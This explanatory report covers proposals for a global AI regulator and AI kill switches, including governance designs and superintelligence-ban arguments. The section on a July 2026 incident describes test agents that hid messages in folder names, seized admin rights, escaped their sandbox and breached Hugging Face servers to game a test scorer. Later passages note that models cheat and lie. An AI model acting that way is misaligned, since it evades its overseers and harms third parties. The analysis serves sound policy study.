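# A global AI regulator and an AI "kill switch": the proposals, what they would require and the objections

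## What the two proposals are and why they are under discussion

States would create an international AI regulator and give it the authority to set rules for the most advanced AI, and to check compliance or enforce those rules. An AI "kill switch" is the popular name for an arrangement to shut down an AI system in an emergency. Both proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Neither idea is new. In 2024 the governor of California, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required AI companies to have a kill switch. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) reports that on 18 September 2026 he ordered a panel of experts to study one. Most of the events that changed the politics between the veto and the order happened in the summer and autumn of 2026.

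### How developers make and run a frontier model

A frontier model begins with a training run. Thousands of specialised chips process a very large body of text, code and images, and a training program repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model to improve its predictions. Further rounds reward the model for completing tasks. Developers measure training compute, the amount of calculation this takes, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Many proposals apply only above a compute threshold, which is a set amount of training compute or number of chips. A regulator could act at this stage by licensing large runs, capping them or counting the chips.

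Training an AI model produces a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, so a rule might require developers to guard the weights, and a shutdown might mean locking them away or deleting them. These measures work only while the developer controls every copy. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall them.

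Running a trained model to produce answers or actions is called inference. It takes place in data centres, often in several countries, with many copies of one model running at once. Backup systems take over if some equipment fails, which is one reason why, as The Indian Express notes, there is no single plug that could be pulled to stop a model.

Developers and their customers connect models to tools such as web browsers, email accounts and programs that execute code. An AI agent is a model that uses such tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Someone can stop an agent without shutting down the model by cancelling passwords or blocking network traffic to cut its connections. HeadTopics' *Global AI Regulation and Control Measures Under Scrutiny*, a summary of a Guardian article of early December 2026, describes a kill switch as several layers of intervention, from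 closing an app to physically disconnecting a data centre, rather than a single red button.

### The risks that the proposals answer

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI defined it similarly in its first report, in September 2026, and treated it as a practical threshold, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The gravest version of this worry concerns superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, in a post quoted in Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. This is a personal estimate that nobody can test. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, doubts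 that precise probabilities are of much use here.

Misuse is a different problem, because the danger comes from the user, whose instructions the system follows. The usual examples are cyberattacks and biological weapons. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told Parliament that AI tools had enabled a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, though Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) adds that the authorities had not yet determined who was behind it.

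Another concern is the race between developers. It is the main argument for making a regulator international, because a rule that binds every competitor lets developers be cautious without falling behind. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, argued that even developers who fear the technology feel unable to slow down, since a rival company or country could move ahead. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, replied that companies that want to slow down can simply do so. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says they would at least need a waiver from competition law, so that a joint slowdown does not count as collusion. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* describes the exchange. A kill switch does little about the race, but it addresses loss of control and, where the model still runs on its developer's machines, misuse.

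### The three parts of a kill switch

The phrase "kill switch" covers three separate things. A shutdown capability is the technical ability to slow, suspend or stop an AI system. A trigger is the sign or rule by which people decide when to use that capability. A shutdown authority is the legal power to order its use.

Suppose an AI agent at a software firm starts copying hospital records to an unknown address. The firm's engineers have only the capability to cut it off, and they may let it run if nobody has settled what counts as an emergency. A security company that sees the records arrive has a clear trigger for action but no access to the firm's servers and no right to give orders. A ministry may have the authority to order a shutdown but learn of the theft too late, or find that a copy of the model is running on a machine abroad that it cannot reach.

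Public debate often fails to separate the parts. Rai's *AI firms may need mandatory 'kill switches', says Anthropic co-founder* reports that Clark told the BBC most major AI laboratories can already "pull the plug", and that he asked whether the law should require this and let a third party verify it. His claim is about capability and comes from the companies themselves. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* raises the opposite problem, arguing that legal power to halt a model means little once copies of its weights are in circulation. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, argues for the idea and also addresses who should hold the switch. The group wants companies and governments each to have one and suggests that there could also be an international one. It complains that governments currently have no infrastructure for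 detecting an AI emergency or responding to it.

### What counts as an international regulator

Several bodies already deal with AI across borders, but most of them are not regulators. A forum such as the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, brings governments together to talk and sign declarations. A scientific panel such as the UN's assesses evidence and has no power over any company. Government AI safety institutes compare methods of testing models through a voluntary network, and any member may ignore the result. A regulator, as the term is used here, could tell a developer or a state what to do and then check or compel compliance. Verification means the methods that parties to an agreement use to check that the others keep it. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to this kind of regulation, since it binds companies in all the member states, but it does not bind the governments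 of the United States or China.

Many current plans leave open what powers a global regulator would have. More than 30 political leaders have called for an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), but such an agency might inspect or merely advise. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN on AI, has a more definite proposal. She wants an independent organisation to oversee global standards, working through the UN.

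In a 2023 paper, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil combined proposals for an international body for the most advanced AI and a means of shutting down dangerous systems. The two complement each other because a shutdown in one country achieves little if a laboratory in another keeps running the same kind of system.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It used a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to turn a known software weakness into a working attack. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran the test in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet. Some agents ran on the model GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of what followed was the work of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

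OpenAI's technical report of 26 August traces the trouble back to May, when agents began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, a shared store of software packages. On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents carried on until the store broke down on 4 July. OpenAI then made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several warning signs that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI had an alarm and could have stopped the run in June, but it had no trigger that turned the alarm into a decision to stop.

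On 8 July agents set up a new message board, this time by writing their messages into the names of folders. By the following night they had reached the public internet through further flaws in Artifactory. There they found login credentials belonging to users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they used these credentials, together with weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems, to run code on 41 of its production servers and download four private code repositories.

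Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent but did not know whose, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about different activity inside OpenAI's systems led to an investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible for the intrusion. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July.

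The number of agents comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid, and examined about 1,300 transcripts. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. These figures are approximate because the investigators had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the analysis, and because a small part of the activity is missing from their data.

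The two reports differ on the purpose of the attack. OpenAI describes agents that were looking for solutions to the test. METR concludes that the main purpose was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that agents with impossible tasks could get a passing score. In both accounts the agents were trying to cheat on the test, and neither report describes an attempt to seize power or do harm for its own sake.

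OpenAI did not switch the attack off. Hugging Face said that it had caught and contained the intrusion, and METR found that activity wound down after many agents' runs had ended on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish. OpenAI's own shutdown followed the stages described above, starting on 20 July, when it stopped the active tests and began to cut network access. By 23 July it had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, and it had locked the weights. On 25 July it halted training and inference for the research model and its derivatives, and on 29 July it found and stopped one more version. The process took nine days, even though the company owned the machines and had every reason to hurry.

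Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls the episode a significant loss of control. Gary McGraw, a security researcher, blames a badly engineered sandbox and sees no runaway AI, in an interview reported in The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026). McGraw's explanation is plausible, but there is still a case for outside rules, since inspectors might catch weak engineering at a leading laboratory. A kill switch law that only required an off button would not have changed what happened in June, because the damaging failure was in noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

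### How the proposals reached mainstream politics

In March 2026, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues asked how a crisis could lead to global coordination (*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, 2026), but the first political response to July's events was national. By 30 July, members of the US Congress from both parties had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (Fortune, 2026). In Britain, members of the House of Lords called for a kill switch in early September (Fadilpašić, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, 2026). The government had rejected such calls by 14 September (Hale, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, 2026).

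Coxon's resignation brought the subject to a far larger public. His post, which accused the companies of gambling with people's lives, drew 153 million views in 36 hours. Days later Amodei called for a slower pace of development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who runs a rival laboratory, endorsed the call. Miotti, who now leads ControlAI, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down is not enough because it leaves the danger in place. He points to a bill to prohibit superintelligence that Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced on 8 September. President Trump called the warnings a "HOAX". By 20 September the American bill had stalled.

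Further incidents kept the matter in the news. In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. In October it disclosed four more incidents, two of which it classed as critical and had not discovered or disclosed until months afterwards (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). California sued the company on 16 November over the July attack. The state alleges that OpenAI had internally admitted at least 80 cases of agents acting outside their limits, according to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*. OpenAI disputes the suit and objects that it singles out one company for risks the whole industry faces.

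Some alarms were unfounded. When outages hit Microsoft, an American airline and the US aviation authority in November, the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be the cause. Investigations pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. A shutdown authority would have to make such judgements within hours, and the American bill would give the shutdown power to Mullin's department.

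Burnham's statement of 30 November brought the question to heads of government. He said that AI was at a "tipping point", and that Britain would use its year in the chair of the G20 to seek a "Manchester compact" at a summit in November 2027. Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي* lists the compact's four aims: human intervention when a system departs from its goals, openness from developers about risks and incidents, evaluation by independent experts, and steering AI towards beneficial uses. The first aim is close to a shutdown capability, though the British government had rejected a kill switch eleven weeks earlier. The compact is still a British proposal, and it would create principles but no regulator. In early December Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next model to make it safer and more secure, and the Guardian listed a UN framework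 and a kill switch among the options, along with nationalising AI companies and Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for the public to own half of them.

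## The case for an international body that sets standards and inspects

Supporters of an international regulator want a permanent body with staff who write safety standards for frontier models and inspectors who check that developers meet them. Britain's proposed compact, by contrast, would commit governments to principles and leave each to act on its own. The regulator's supporters expect companies to keep building more capable systems and do not ask them to stop. They object that each government now sets its own rules, or none, for a technology that spreads beyond the country where it was built.

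### Why national rules may fall short

A country's laws protect it poorly against AI systems that people build and run elsewhere. Eleven researchers, some of them employed by Google DeepMind and OpenAI, were early to make this point, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). They argued that national regulation may fail to protect even the country that adopts it, because people can use AI products from abroad and because accidents and misuse have effects across borders. If Kenya banned a model that is good at hacking, for example, criminals abroad could still use it against Kenyan banks.

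Competition can discourage governments from regulating alone. Suppose two rival developers in different countries each need three months to test a new model properly. If only one government requires the tests, its developer falls three months behind, but if both do, neither loses ground. Ho and colleagues noted that opponents of AI regulation were already appealing to national competitiveness in 2023, and thought this pressure might grow as the technology advanced. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (Hausenloy and Dennis, 2023) describes the situation as a tragedy of the commons, in which each party's sensible choice ruins something they all share, in this case society's capacity to absorb new technology without disaster. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, similarly warned of a "race to the bottom on AI safety" in September 2026, according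 to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

An international body would give countries without a frontier AI developer, such as Moldova and Kenya, a say in the standards. Their citizens will use frontier models and may suffer when those models fail, but a handful of companies, and at most their home governments, decide how much testing is enough. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister told the UN Security Council in 2023 that states should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor AI if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged. An international body could also give these countries test results from a source other than the developer, which may be worth more to them than a say in the standards, since few could examine a frontier model themselves.

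A less familiar argument is commercial. Ho and colleagues point out that developers may hesitate to sell their models in countries with unsuitable or conflicting rules. A small country's regulator may also lack the expertise to write good rules from scratch. A common standard would help with both problems, which is one reason the idea can appeal to governments that want more AI.

The case for an international body depends on how large the shared danger is. If the harm from a bad model stayed mostly in the country that built it, or if each country could protect itself with ordinary technical defences, national law would be enough. Ho and colleagues make their support for a regulator conditional on these two points. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is mixed evidence. A failure at one company did damage at another, but Hugging Face says it contained the intrusion itself.

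### Four kinds of institution

Ho and colleagues first list eight functions that need to be performed, ranging from safety research to control over the supply of chips, and then group them into four model institutions. They do not claim that any of the four is sure to work.

A Commission on Frontier AI would gather experts to assess the scientific evidence on the risks and benefits, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. The proposal's weakness is that there is little research to assess. A recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers, and in 2023 there was no comparable body of research on the risks of advanced AI. When there is little evidence, governments have more room to push their own views through the experts they nominate. The UN's scientific panel on AI is now a body of roughly this kind.

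A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced AI and supply it to countries that cannot afford their own, as the Gavi partnership does with vaccines. It could offer membership as a reward for accepting safety rules. But a general-purpose model that helps chemists develop medicines may also help someone make a poison, so the Collaborative could spread that danger too. Many poor countries also lack the education and infrastructure to make much use of such a model.

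An AI Safety Project, modeled on the European particle physics laboratory CERN, would bring leading researchers together and give them a large supply of computing power. They would study how to make advanced systems reliable and hard to misuse. They would need access to companies' best models, which companies may refuse because a visiting researcher could copy the weights. The project might also draw safety specialists away from the laboratories that build these systems.

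An Advanced AI Governance Organization comes closest to a regulator. It would set standards, help governments put them into practice and perhaps monitor compliance. In the least intrusive form of monitoring, countries would report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. A stricter form would check whether each country has adopted the right rules and enforces them, as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does for air travel and the Financial Action Task Force does for money laundering. In the most intrusive form, inspectors would find large data centres and go inside. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive.

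Ho and colleagues see several weaknesses in this organisation. International standard-setting is slow, and states need a reason to join. The organisation would also struggle to define what it covers, because billions of people already use AI and a model at the frontier one year is outdated and widely available the next. They suggest that a small group of frontier states could act first on urgent risks. That would be quicker, but it would exclude the countries that an international body was partly meant to give a say, and they concede that states may be harder to enlist later.

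### An atomic agency for AI

The best-known proposal for a regulator that inspects AI systems came from the industry. In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a post called *Governance of superintelligence*. They wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for efforts to build superintelligence. Any project above a threshold of capability or computing power would come under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies could first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then put it into law. They wanted the agency to focus on existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to each country.

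Guterres took up the comparison in June 2023. Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, used it in September 2026, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

Hausenloy and Dennis write that companies asking for an inspector are usually suspected of wanting to advertise the power of their products, gain influence in the debate over regulation, or draw attention away from harms that AI already does. But the two writers also note that hundreds of independent academics have signed a statement of concern, and that several founders of AI laboratories voiced the same concern before they founded them. Whether the design would work matters more here than the companies' motives.

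The IAEA's inspectors check that states have not diverted nuclear material from peaceful to military use. A similar agency for AI could monitor advanced chips instead. Frontier training needs large numbers of them and only a few countries make them, so the agency could try to track them from the factory to the data centre. Inspectors would compare the chips they found with those a country had declared, and ask how the chips had been used. Whether they could do this reliably is a separate technical question.

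The comparison gets weaker once training is over, because anyone who holds a model's weights can easily copy them, which is impossible with enriched uranium. Inspectors would also have a harder judgement to make, since they would have to predict how a system will behave in situations that nobody has tried, rather than look for missing material. Hausenloy and Dennis stress that tests cannot prove a model safe. An agency could therefore borrow the IAEA's method for keeping track of equipment, but it would still need another basis for deciding which models are acceptable.

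### Certifying states instead of companies

Robert Trager, one of the eleven researchers behind the four models, proposed a less intrusive design with other colleagues in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). States would create an International AI Organization to certify national jurisdictions rather than companies or individual AI projects. A state would earn certification by overseeing its own developers to an international standard. Other states would ban imports of goods from uncertified states if AI was used to produce them, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to those states. The design has a precedent in aviation, where countries close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without ICAO certification.

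Suppose a country called Talmere has one frontier developer, Corvane. Talmere passes a law requiring Corvane to register its largest training runs, let outside evaluators test each model before release and report serious incidents, and it sets up a national regulator to enforce the law. Assessors from the international organisation then visit the regulator. They read the law, review a sample of case files and ask whether the regulator has ever delayed a release. They don't inspect Corvane's models. They are satisfied with what they find and certify Talmere, which allows Corvane to sell its services abroad and buy foreign chips.

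Two years later, a competitor is about to overtake Corvane. The company asks permission to release a model before the evaluators have finished, and a minister tells the regulator to agree. Criminals use the new model to break into a bank in a neighbouring country. When the assessors return, they find the waiver in the files. Because Corvane had permission, they record the failure as the government's. The organisation gives Talmere ninety days to restore the testing rule and withdraws the certificate when the government lets the deadline pass.

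The other member states now use their own trade laws to block Corvane's services and stop shipments of chips. They also turn away Talmere's cars, because the carmakers use a Corvane model to design them. The carmakers have broken no rule, but they have lost their export markets and complain loudly to the government. Talmere restores the tests, the assessors come back, and the country regains its certificate.

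The organisation in this story has few powers: it has no police, no access to trade secrets and no authority to give orders to companies. These limits appeal to governments that guard their sovereignty. Pressure on Talmere comes from the threat of losing access to other members' markets and chips, which works only if Talmere needs them more than it wants the lead in AI. A country with a huge domestic market and its own chip factories would have less to fear.

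Customs officers can see where an aircraft has come from, but they cannot tell by looking at a car or an accounting program whether an uncertified model helped to design it. If Corvane published its weights, people abroad could download the model regardless of the import rules. The assessors examine how a government supervises its developers, so they would miss a secret training run that the national regulator had missed.

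### Red lines and the leaders' call

Another campaign, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, began with prohibitions. The journalist Maria Ressa announced it in September 2025 at a UN meeting for the organisation's 80th anniversary. According to the press release from the French Center for AI Safety (2025), national efforts alone could not manage a technology that crosses borders. Its signatories urge governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear and verifiable limits for AI, with robust enforcement. The campaign wants a treaty with a clear list of prohibitions, auditable verification, and an independent body to oversee both.

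The campaign has not committed to a particular list of bans. According to CoinGeek, its examples include bans on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, on weapons that kill without meaningful human control, on social scoring and mass surveillance, and on the uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. The approach has a political advantage, because governments that disagree about how AI should develop may still agree that a few outcomes are unacceptable. However, such bans are hard to draft. Nobody released the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and a company that hosts AI models may not count as critical infrastructure, so a ban in these words might not have covered that attack. Governments have not yet agreed on any such bans, and the deadline is the end of December.

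Støre and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, took up the idea of an institution on 21 September 2026, when they launched an appeal at UN headquarters in New York. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) sets out its three demands. First, companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. Second, governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Third, UN member states should start from their existing arrangements and look into founding an international institution that would set standards, "enable verification" and call governments together when AI reached certain levels of capability.

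The leaders' wording is more cautious than some coverage suggested. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, describes a body that would "verify compliance". The leaders wrote "enable verification", which an institution could do by approving inspection methods and leaving the inspections to others. The proposed body would convene states when a model crossed a threshold, but the leaders do not propose letting it order anyone to stop. They direct their demand for mandatory testing at companies and do not specify who would make it mandatory.

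The appeal had 22 initial signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission:

- the presidents of Finland, Latvia, Moldova, Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa;
- the heads of government of Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain, Australia, Canada and Singapore;
- the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates;
- Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission.

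The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign, so the signatories do not include the home countries of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or their Chinese competitors. Most signatories would be subject to the rules as users of frontier AI, which fits the argument that some countries bear risks without having a say. An institution founded by the signatories alone would have few frontier developers to inspect.

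The appeal binds nobody and creates no agency, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. It does not define the thresholds or set up a global testing regime. Governments would have to negotiate all of this.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the leaders have misread the problem. In his view, society is losing control of the companies, and the technology is secondary. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on as before. The European Union and the US government could enforce existing European law and existing laws against computer attacks today, he says, and the prospect of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the companies' recklessness.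 California's lawsuit against OpenAI is an attempt to hold a developer liable in this way. Spielkamp is right that courts can begin sooner than a treaty body. But a court usually acts after the damage, and only where it has jurisdiction over the company, so Kenya and Moldova would have to wait for prosecutors in California or Brussels to act. Governments could also enforce existing laws while negotiating a global agreement.

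France, which had stayed off the September list, published a declaration on 9 November. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the leaders' appeal among the efforts that laid the groundwork for cooperation. Its first listed commitment is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Later that month, Guterres asked governments to draw up, within a year, a framework that would include all countries in managing the risks of AI, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The year would end at about the time of Andy Burnham's planned summit in November 2027. The framework could be another set of principles or the charter of an inspectorate.

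Guterres and Wendy Hall both see a central role for the UN, and Hall wants an independent organisation for global standards to work through it. The best argument for using the UN is that nearly every state is already a member, including those that would never be invited to join a group of AI powers. Hausenloy and Dennis add that the UN has a record of establishing norms that states then respect, such as those of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. They also list slow procedures, little technical expertise in AI and limited authority over private companies as its weaknesses. Hall's proposal addresses some of these, because an independent organisation could hire its own experts and still draw its legitimacy from the UN, but it would still need the member states' agreement.

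### What such a body would need

The institution's founders will have to settle its mandate, thresholds, access, staff, funding and penalties. The mandate comes first, because its legal basis limits everything else. Two UN bodies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change by resolution, and it can only advise. The International Civil Aviation Organization has more authority because it is based on a treaty, the Chicago Convention, which almost every country has joined. A body whose inspectors enter data centres would also need a treaty, or at least the formal consent of each country they visit.

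Thresholds determine which models fall under the rules. A threshold based on training compute is easy to apply but goes out of date. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years, and a threshold set to catch it now would soon miss equally capable models. The September appeal refers to capability thresholds, which follow the danger more closely but require someone to find out what a model can do. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, had been public for months before outside researchers showed that they could adapt it to produce music.

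Evaluators can learn a good deal by sending a model questions and tasks over an ordinary connection, but to study its inner workings they need its weights, which are the company's most valuable secret. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research read the transcripts at OpenAI with the company's cooperation, but a regulator would need a right of entry whether or not the company cooperated.

Staff may be the scarcest resource. Hausenloy and Dennis reported in 2023 that only a few dozen leading experts were evaluating advanced models, and any new body would compete for such experts with national regulators and the companies it inspected. An inspectorate would also cost far more than the IPCC, whose proposed budget for 2022 was about $6 million, because it would have to employ full-time evaluators and give them computing power. If developers or two or three rich states paid for it, they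 might gain influence over it.

Trade restrictions like those against Talmere are one possible penalty. Ho and colleagues also suggest rewards, such as access to advanced AI or computing power for countries that take part. Some standards spread with little compulsion. For example, many countries outside the Financial Action Task Force follow its money-laundering rules because they consider it in their interest. But frontier AI is a harder case, because a government may believe that breaking the rules would give it a decisive advantage.

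### The objection that no existing agency fits

Almost every proposal compares its planned body to an existing agency. Hausenloy and Dennis examined four of these comparisons for the United Nations University and concluded that nobody could "copy-paste" any of the agencies. The IAEA depends on agreed standards, which AI lacks, and it deals with states, whereas private companies build most frontier models. CERN is a joint research project and has never tried to prevent others from building particle accelerators. The IPCC cannot enforce anything.

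ICAO is a better precedent because it respects national sovereignty and has treaty authority. But it takes two years on average to adopt a new standard, by which time a frontier model is obsolete. Its standards also apply mainly to certifying and operating aircraft, while much of the risk from AI arises in research and development. The attack of July 2026, for example, began in a test, and a model that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of it. The leaders' demand for testing before deployment has the same gap, because a rule that took effect only when a company prepared to release a model would have applied too late or not at all.

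These criticisms are sound objections to copying an existing agency whole, which the more careful proposals avoid. Trager's design takes certification from aviation and lets national regulators deal with the companies, so an agency made up of states does not have to regulate private firms directly. A treaty could partly solve the problem of speed by requiring tests but leaving their content to a small expert body that can revise them every few months, in line with Ho and colleagues' suggestion that a regulator work with faster-moving experts. The treaty could also apply from the start of a large training run, so that it covered models under development.

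Hausenloy and Dennis recommend combining features of several agencies, starting with the easiest. In 2023 they thought a global regulator was premature and that the UN should first build norms and a shared understanding of the risks. They considered a scaled-down version of the IPCC the most promising first step. The UN now has its scientific panel, and the debate has moved on to what should follow. An agency modeled on the IAEA would need American support, and their warning still applies that they expected the US government to prefer its own regulators and auditors to international ones.

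## The case for a treaty that stops superintelligence, with a shutdown mechanism

An inspectorate for frontier AI would let companies keep building more capable models as long as they met its standards. Some researchers and campaigners think no inspector could make superintelligence safe, so they want a treaty that bans building it. Most versions would keep the ban until someone can show that superintelligence is safe. Some of their plans also include a way to halt dangerous systems quickly.

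Supporters of the treaty argue that superintelligence may come soon and that nobody knows how to control it. They say one uncontrolled system, built anywhere, would endanger everyone, so development has to stop in every country. Critics dispute every step of this argument.

### How soon superintelligence might arrive

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, make the fullest version of the argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They point out that in five years AI went from systems that could not hold a conversation to systems that solve hard exam questions and, according to some technology companies, write much of those companies' code. A few more years at that pace might take AI past human ability in nearly every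 field. Progress could also speed up once AI systems do AI research themselves, because each generation would help to build the next. The researchers cite independent experts whose median dates for that development range from 2028 to 2033.

Such forecasts are unreliable, and a government that acted on one might halt a valuable industry decades too early. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, cited Dario Amodei's belief that human-level AI could emerge within two or three years. That period has passed, and experts do not agree that human-level AI has emerged. Scher and colleagues reply that the uncertainty is a reason to stop early, because nobody can predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, and a government that waits for a clear sign may get it too late. Their reply is reasonable, but it would have justified a halt at any time in the past, so the case for a halt still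 depends on evidence that the danger is near.

Some of that evidence now comes from the British government. The Associated Press reports that its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, believes, though it is not certain, that AI could outpace people's ability to oversee it. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by 10 Downing Street, Andy Burnham warns that AI development may soon involve little or no human work.

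### Whether anyone could control it

Programmers write the instructions in ordinary software and can correct a faulty one. A frontier model has hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights, which nobody can read as instructions. So nobody can give a model a goal by editing its weights, or be sure how it will act in a situation unlike its training. Alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend, remains unsolved.

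Scher and colleagues argue that developers are unlikely to solve alignment in time because they have not solved much easier problems. Users can still get around a model's restrictions by wording a request cleverly, and models still cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent this. In a later example, agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test.

AI companies hope that AI will do much of the alignment research. If thousands of copies of a capable model worked on the problem, a short pause might be enough. The MIRI researchers concede that this could work if companies became far more cautious, but call it a gamble. Early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and systems strong enough to solve it may be too dangerous to build before it is solved. Developers would also have to trust the systems doing the research, or find a way to get useful work from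 them without that trust.

The MIRI researchers expect alignment to fail on the present course, but they argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a treaty, since governments guard against nuclear power accidents that are hundreds of times less likely. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents put the chance lower, and all the answers are opinions. But anyone who rejects the argument has to be confident that the risk is very small, and current alignment research gives little reason for that confidence.

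### Why one system would be enough

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is well regarded even though India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside it and North Korea did so after leaving. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the longer edition of the MIRI paper, argues in its commentary on the draft treaty that one such failure would defeat a ban on superintelligence. It compares a single superintelligence built outside the treaty to a mass exchange of nuclear weapons.

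Scher and colleagues doubt that defences such as vaccines and software patches, the usual way of managing dangerous technologies, would be enough against the dangers of advanced AI. They say some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, are cheap to carry out and very hard to stop. Even where defence wins in the end, attackers may have AI that can break into a power grid before the grid's owners have used similar AI to fix its vulnerabilities. A superintelligence might also invent weapons that nobody has prepared for.

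The point about biological weapons is plausible, but nobody can test the one about unknown weapons. The danger also depends heavily on whether a rogue system would face other AI systems of similar ability, which might help contain it if their owners could trust them. The claim that one system endangers everyone therefore depends on the claim that nobody can control such systems.

### From danger to prohibition

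Governments could accept the argument so far and still prefer to license superintelligence rather than ban it. The MIRI researchers answer that regulators and standards bodies do not know how to align it either, so they could not tell a safe application from an unsafe one. This is a good argument against licensing superintelligence, but it works less well against licensing current models, which inspectors can test and developers can withdraw. The draft treaty restricts ordinary frontier training anyway, because nobody knows how close to superintelligence a developer can safely go.

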